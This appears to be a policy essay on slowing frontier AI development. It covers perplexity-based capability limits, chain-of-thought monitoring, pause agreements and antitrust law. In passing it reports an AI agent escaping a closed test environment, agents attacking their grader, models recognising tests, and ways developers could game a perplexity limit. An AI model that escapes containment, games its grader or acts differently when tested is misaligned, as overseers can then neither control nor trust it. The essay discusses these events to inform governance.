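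Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. The job he gave embedded evaluators includes checking that companies keep their commitments, so METR's staff could presumably check this one.

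Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Because Anthropic changed its schedule while work was under way, the delay is better evidence of restraint than a statement would be. But no rival had to do anything in return, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway.

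### Measuring a model by how well it predicts code

Amodei's speed limit controls when a company may use a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, instead proposed limiting how capable a model may become. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued on 22 November that developers should compare their models by perplexity.

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. In later training, developers teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and the other methods mostly make use of it. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining.

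To calculate log-perplexity, OpenAI gives a pretrained model some text and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the log-perplexity is −(ln p₁ + ... + ln p_N)/N. For example, if a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of one half and one quarter, the log-perplexity is the average of 0.69 and 1.39, or 1.04. Perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the "loss", and better models have a lower loss.

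The choice of text matters because a model can memorise text it was trained on. OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 on, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of the training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Outsiders cannot repeat the test without that code.

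overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, describes the abilities that OpenAI associates with them. The middle column below converts each value into the probability that the model typically gave the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Associated abilities |
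|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | About 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities that nobody can yet specify |

Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at scores 0.06 to 0.08 below 0.76. That small drop is about the same size as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He also thinks each further reduction may bring a larger gain in ability as models approach the lowest possible score. That score is above zero, because some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, but nobody knows its exact value.

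OpenAI's scores fell unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, but GPT-6.2 was a huge improvement on GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the way the scores were measured might explain the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that the test uses only a small amount of code.

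A limit based on these scores would also be partly a guess about the score at which models become dangerous. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers could agree to stop at 0.70, for example, without knowing what a model scoring 0.71 could do.

### What would lift the first limit

Pachocki proposed "common limits", which would combine perplexity with other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

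In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, looking for signs that it intends to cheat or deceive. The method fails if the written reasoning stops reflecting what the model is doing. Pachocki expects today's main auditing methods to get worse as models improve, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. He also thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, so the monitoring may be needed soon.

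Developers would therefore have to agree on both the score at which to stop and the test that a new monitoring method must pass. The test could be harder to settle. A developer stopped at the limit would have a strong reason to declare its monitoring good enough, much as the genome teams chose whichever measure of completeness suited them.

It is also unclear whether the limit would lift for every company at once. Pachocki wrote of "our ability" to monitor AI, which suggests a milestone for the whole field. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, in restating the proposal, wrote that companies would wait until "their ability" had reached the milestone. Companies would have a reason to share safety research if one company's success lifted the limit for all of them. If each had to qualify separately, the first to do so would gain a lead, and companies could end up racing to reach the milestone.

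Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman recommended perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

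Altman and Brockman also argued that shared limits would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and they wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The employees had described the same competitive pressure in July, and a limit that every serious competitor obeyed would reduce it.

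### What Anthropic found missing from the score

Kaplan, who is also Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked Pachocki for sharing data that companies rarely release and published Anthropic's own curve. But he warned that the two curves use different scales because each company tests its models on its own code, so readers can compare how quickly the scores are falling but not the scores themselves.

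Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose OpenAI splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.99 per token, for a total of 990. If another company splits the same code into 1,300 tokens and its model predicts the whole piece equally well, that model's loss per token is 990/1,300, or 0.76. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems. Measuring the loss per character would correct for the difference in tokens, but not for the difference in the code itself.

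Kaplan's main objection was that perplexity ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Much of that comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers or actions and developers' software rewards the successful ones. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these figures from his post, with ability measured on an index that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
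|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but o1 is 15.5 points more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. If developers had agreed never to go below 0.90, the rule would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, even though o3 was more capable.

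Kaplan also thought that developers could change the score by altering how they arranged training or formatted the test. The AI Futures Project's Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. A developer could presumably train a model to predict that letter badly, which would keep its perplexity above the limit without making it much less useful. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a definite number.

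Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, as the 1922 limits on battleships pushed navies toward cruisers. He warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". One plausible reason is that a system trained to earn rewards can learn to cheat, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they attacked their grader.

Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the gains that come after pretraining. His proposal also allowed for "other measurements" without specifying them. Kaplan suggested measuring overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Combining measurements would make the limit harder to get around than using perplexity alone, but would give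 the companies more to dispute.

### How much a perplexity limit might slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. He used reasoning models with downloadable weights so that he could measure each one's perplexity on the same text. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

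If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would. The models in his sample came from developers who were also free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, those developers would probably move staff and computing power into later training, so progress there could be faster than in his data.

Even so, a slowdown of a third or a half would be worthwhile if safety research kept its pace. Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing down, and could be part of a better system.

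### Whose interests the limits serve

Some critics distrust any limits that AI companies write for themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. It was preparing to go public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Landymore mocked Altman's fear that AI was moving too fast, implying that Altman himself could do something about it.

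David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that companies have shaped rules to benefit themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Amodei had written in September that people often accused Anthropic of this when it asked for regulation.

The accusation fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so the leading companies might gain from making them compulsory. A ceiling on ability would disadvantage the leader most, because its rivals could keep catching up until they reached it. OpenAI also gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress by publishing its perplexity scores. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz,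 2026) notes with approval that Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws and AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, both of which a company seeking easy rules for itself would be unlikely to request.

Mowshowitz has a different objection, that the safety standards Anthropic is setting are far too low to justify speeding up the industry. Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull the industry toward safer practices by competing at the front of it, but admits that being ahead also speeds everyone up.

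### The number, the verifier and the penalty

According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review on 7 December that "we must establish a stopping point". Neither he nor anyone else had proposed a number for it. OpenAI could not choose one from its own curve, because the same number would mean something different at Anthropic. The companies would first need a common test, perhaps on code that an outside body kept secret from all of them.

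The developers have not chosen a verifier either. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that companies kept to the limits, while Kaplan suggested using the evaluators already working inside companies. METR is an obvious candidate because it works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would probably need more access at OpenAI. Mowshowitz has also called on Google and other developers to publish their scores. If only two companies observed a limit, both would worry about the others.

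OpenAI's proposals include no penalty for a company that crosses a limit. Amodei's outline would enforce limits by letting the government block risky training, but Congress would first have to make it law.

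## Whether the historical settlements carry over to AI developers

In a 2024 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the technology policy specialist Lilian Coral proposed the Human Genome Project (HGP) as a model for governing AI. Coral argued that comparisons with nuclear weapons had encouraged governments to hoard AI, and that they could instead develop it together, as they had genome sequencing. Coral suggested that a meeting like the one in Bermuda could set rules for releasing language models and keeping them open, and that governments could also pay for an open, public model. Coral credited $3.8 billion of American spending on the HGP with $796 billion in economic impact, and noted that up to 5 percent of the budget went to research on ethical, legal and social questions.

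This account leaves out most of the race. Coral describes Celera's work as a "complementary" programme led by industry, and says the Bermuda rules shaped a whole industry's practices. But those rules depended on grants and never bound Celera, which had private money. Frontier AI developers also have private money, so Coral's plan might work for a public AI project without restraining the companies, and could even give them another competitor.

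Coral concedes that AI has no "neat endpoint" like the HGP's. A more serious difference is that AI developers might not be able to correct a mistake. The genome teams celebrated a draft full of gaps, and scientists filled them in over the next 22 years. A developer that lost control of a system far more capable than people might have no such chance, because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns, the system could end up in charge. Openness also carries a different risk, because anyone can keep a copy of a model's published weights, so its developer cannot recall it if it proves dangerous. Many AI accidents can be repaired, but an agreement that tolerates a hasty finish would be poorly suited to preventing those that cannot.

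For a settlement to reduce racing pressure among AI developers, six things would have to be true:

1. The developers can agree on a line.
2. Outsiders can check whether anyone has crossed it.
3. Rivals can share enough of the prize.
4. The agreement binds everyone who matters.
5. It comes early enough to change what developers do.
6. Competition law allows it.

### Agreeing on a line and checking it

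Developers disagree about AGI and about perplexity, and almost any measure of general ability will favour some of them, but they may not need one. The navies never found a yardstick for cruisers and settled for a rough rate of exchange. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, that avoids measuring general ability. Evaluators would test each model for particular dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Work would resume once the danger had been investigated and the models met agreed safety thresholds. Developers could still argue about what makes two models "similar", but that is a narrower question than whether a system is AGI.

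Checking is harder with AI, which "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A test shows only what evaluators managed to get a model to do, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

However, outside evaluators could verify a halt or a waiting period more reliably than a level of ability, though so far only at companies that give them access. A large training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and people with the access METR has at Anthropic would probably notice one. Similarly, the navies lied about the weight of their ships but did scrap the battleships on the treaty's lists.

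### Sharing a prize made of money and power

Credit is fairly easy to share, because two people can be co-discoverers. But a customer usually subscribes to one company, and a military lead disappears once both sides have the same capability.

Suppose credit makes up 20 of a prize worth 100 and revenue the other 80. If two rivals split only the credit, the gap between winning and losing falls from 100 to 80. In the contest model with r = 1, each rival's spending on racing then falls from 25 to 20. A joint announcement like the one in June 2000 would leave four-fifths of the pressure to race.

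Antitrust law bars competing AI companies from going further by pooling their revenue or dividing up their customers. The railroad companies could divide their route because Congress approved the arrangement. Governments could divide some AI prizes too, for instance by buying from several suppliers, but they have no similar way to share a military lead with a rival country.

Companies can also share things that none of them sells, as the drug companies in the SNP Consortium did. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began exchanging information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This protects their shared lead but doesn't reduce what each could gain by beating the other two.

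However, a settlement can work without dividing the prize. The naval treaties worked by barring countries from building more, and a ceiling on AI could do the same to developers without requiring them to share revenue. Companies at the ceiling would still compete for customers, partly by working on whatever the ceiling did not restrict.

### Companies and countries that do not sign

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic has since said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a better way to decide what to do next. The same could happen if every American company paused and the Chinese ones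 carried on. An agreement between developers also cannot control what people do with copies of open-weight models they have already downloaded.

An agreement among the leaders could still gain some time. Suppose everyone outside it is six months behind. If the leaders stop completely, they stay ahead for six months, and if they slow to half speed, they stay ahead for a year. The outsiders might take longer to catch up, since those who learn by copying the leaders would have less to copy.

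AI developers could make signing less risky by adding a clause like the London naval treaty's escalator clause, so that the limit lapses if an outsider exceeds it. But an outsider could then end the limit for every signatory.

Including China would be better and may be possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing may make sense if the other side is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and a country can influence its rival's choice.

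China's government has supported some joint limits in principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, but it also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement limits one use of AI, but not how capable the systems may become. China would probably resist a ceiling that preserved an American lead, much as many Japanese officers resented the naval ratio. It might more easily accept the same ceiling for everyone, because Chinese developers could catch up to it.

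On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

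Disclosure and independent checks would make a later limit easier to verify, but none of the four items limits capability. G20 declarations are also not legally binding, so governments and companies would need some other reason to comply.

### Acting before the race is nearly over

Rivals often settle late, as the railroad companies did after much of the waste had happened. AI developers have also committed huge sums to chips and data centres, and a company that has paid for them will want to use them.

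An AI agreement that comes too late for one generation of models could still be early for the next. *Against racing to AGI* points out that catastrophic risks could arise at several stages, including long after AGI. AI development may therefore have no equivalent of the last mile of track, after which an agreement can no longer save anything.

Supporters of racing argue that researchers need more capable models to learn how to align them, because findings about weaker ones may not carry over. If they are right, a halt long before models become dangerous would waste some of the time it gained, and a halt just before then would leave little margin for error. This objection applies less to a waiting period that begins once a developer has trained a new model, since researchers could study that model during the wait.

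### What American competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they ordinarily treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, which means that the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. In form, a joint pause is an agreement to limit output. Felstead finds that the risk depends on who makes a promise to whom:

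| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test can still hold back another's products |
| Developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court could find the promise illegal per se |
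| A statute requires developers to pause | Largely removed, because they are obeying the law |

Commitments, verification and penalties make a pause among AI developers more likely to hold, but they are also evidence that competitors have agreed to restrict output.

Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not their customers. But a company could spend years in court settling the question, and would owe three times the damages if it lost. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that employees of leading developers often cite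 antitrust concerns from company lawyers as a central reason for not collaborating more.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint relies largely on the events of one day, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with him. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for an exemption.

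### The exemption proposed in Congress

In that essay, Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. According to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026), OpenAI revealed three days later that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

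Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already proposed a broader exemption. AIP's legislation tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), dates the bill's introduction to 23 July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about serious AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The listed risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to either.

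The bill requires companies to give notice of an agreement, but they don't need permission. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that safety was its "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. The exemption would therefore improve companies' chances of winning a lawsuit, but they would still have to defend against it. The notices would also be secret, so the public could not check what the companies had agreed.

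Officials were wary of any antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senators tried to attach a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

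Companies may be able to do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for it than the debate suggests. Companies could, for example, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

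The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked for views on replacing the guidelines, and the Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) extended the deadline to 21 May. The experts were still asking for guidance in November.

### What European competition law allows

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on technical development as an example. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Developers would have to argue that slower development was a form of progress. They could argue this if it prevents a disaster,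 but the argument would be unusual.

They also could not get clearance in advance, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The European Commission has guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but since 2004 it has written only one soft safe harbour for their joint standards, which covers sustainability. Less drastic cooperation may be easier to defend. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation on AI under EU law and suggested ways to reduce the conflicts it found.

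In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). But the same month, the EU's top antitrust official argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

American and European developers can therefore slow down separately, and can probably share a good deal of safety research. A binding promise between competitors would do the most to reduce the pressure to race, but it also faces the greatest legal obstacles. Legislators could remove those obstacles by making the limit compulsory.

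### Two leaders announce a threshold

Suppose two leading developers, A and B, jointly announce that each has built a system that can do most AI research without human help. A third developer, C, is six months behind and has not signed any agreement.

If A and B agree only on the announcement, they share the credit but keep competing for customers. Each also has a system that can speed up its own research, so the next lead could be larger than the last. In the example from *Against racing to AGI*, each developer gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The announcement changes none of these payoffs, so A and B keep racing. C learns that the threshold is within reach, as OpenAI's competitors did from o1, and its investors see that it is losing. It may cut back on safety tests to catch up, or use an easier test and announce that it has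 crossed the threshold too. The joint announcement has therefore probably made C hurry without slowing A or B.

Suppose A and B also agree to stop for 90 days, with evaluators in both companies and a penalty for cheating. A penalty of 3 with an even chance of detection lowers the expected payoff from cheating by 1.5. Racing alone is then worth 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 each gets if both keep the promise. But if A expects B to cheat, A will cheat too, because it gets 0.5 by cheating and 0 by waiting. A would wait whatever B did only if the expected penalty were above 2. These figures are illustrative, since the argument in *Against racing to AGI* depends only on the order of the original payoffs, but they show why a moderate penalty works only if each company trusts the other to wait.

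C keeps working during the wait and closes half of the six-month gap. A second wait would close the rest. A and B can predict this, so they will probably insist on an escape clause or refuse to stop. If C publishes its model's weights when it reaches the threshold, anyone with enough computing power can use the capability, and A and B have little reason to keep waiting.

They would also face a legal problem because the 90-day stop, unlike the announcement, is an agreement to limit output. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, A and B could notify the Justice Department and cite the danger of self-improving AI. If a subscriber sued, A and B would have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose, even though the pause had also spared each of them the cost of racing the other.

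The incentives change more if C is also bound and no developer may pass the threshold until it has met a common safety standard. C would still want to reach the threshold to sell a product as good as its rivals', but it could spend longer on safety tests without falling further behind. A and B would agree to stop only if they valued the time for safety work more than their six-month lead. Otherwise, a government would have to require all three to stop.
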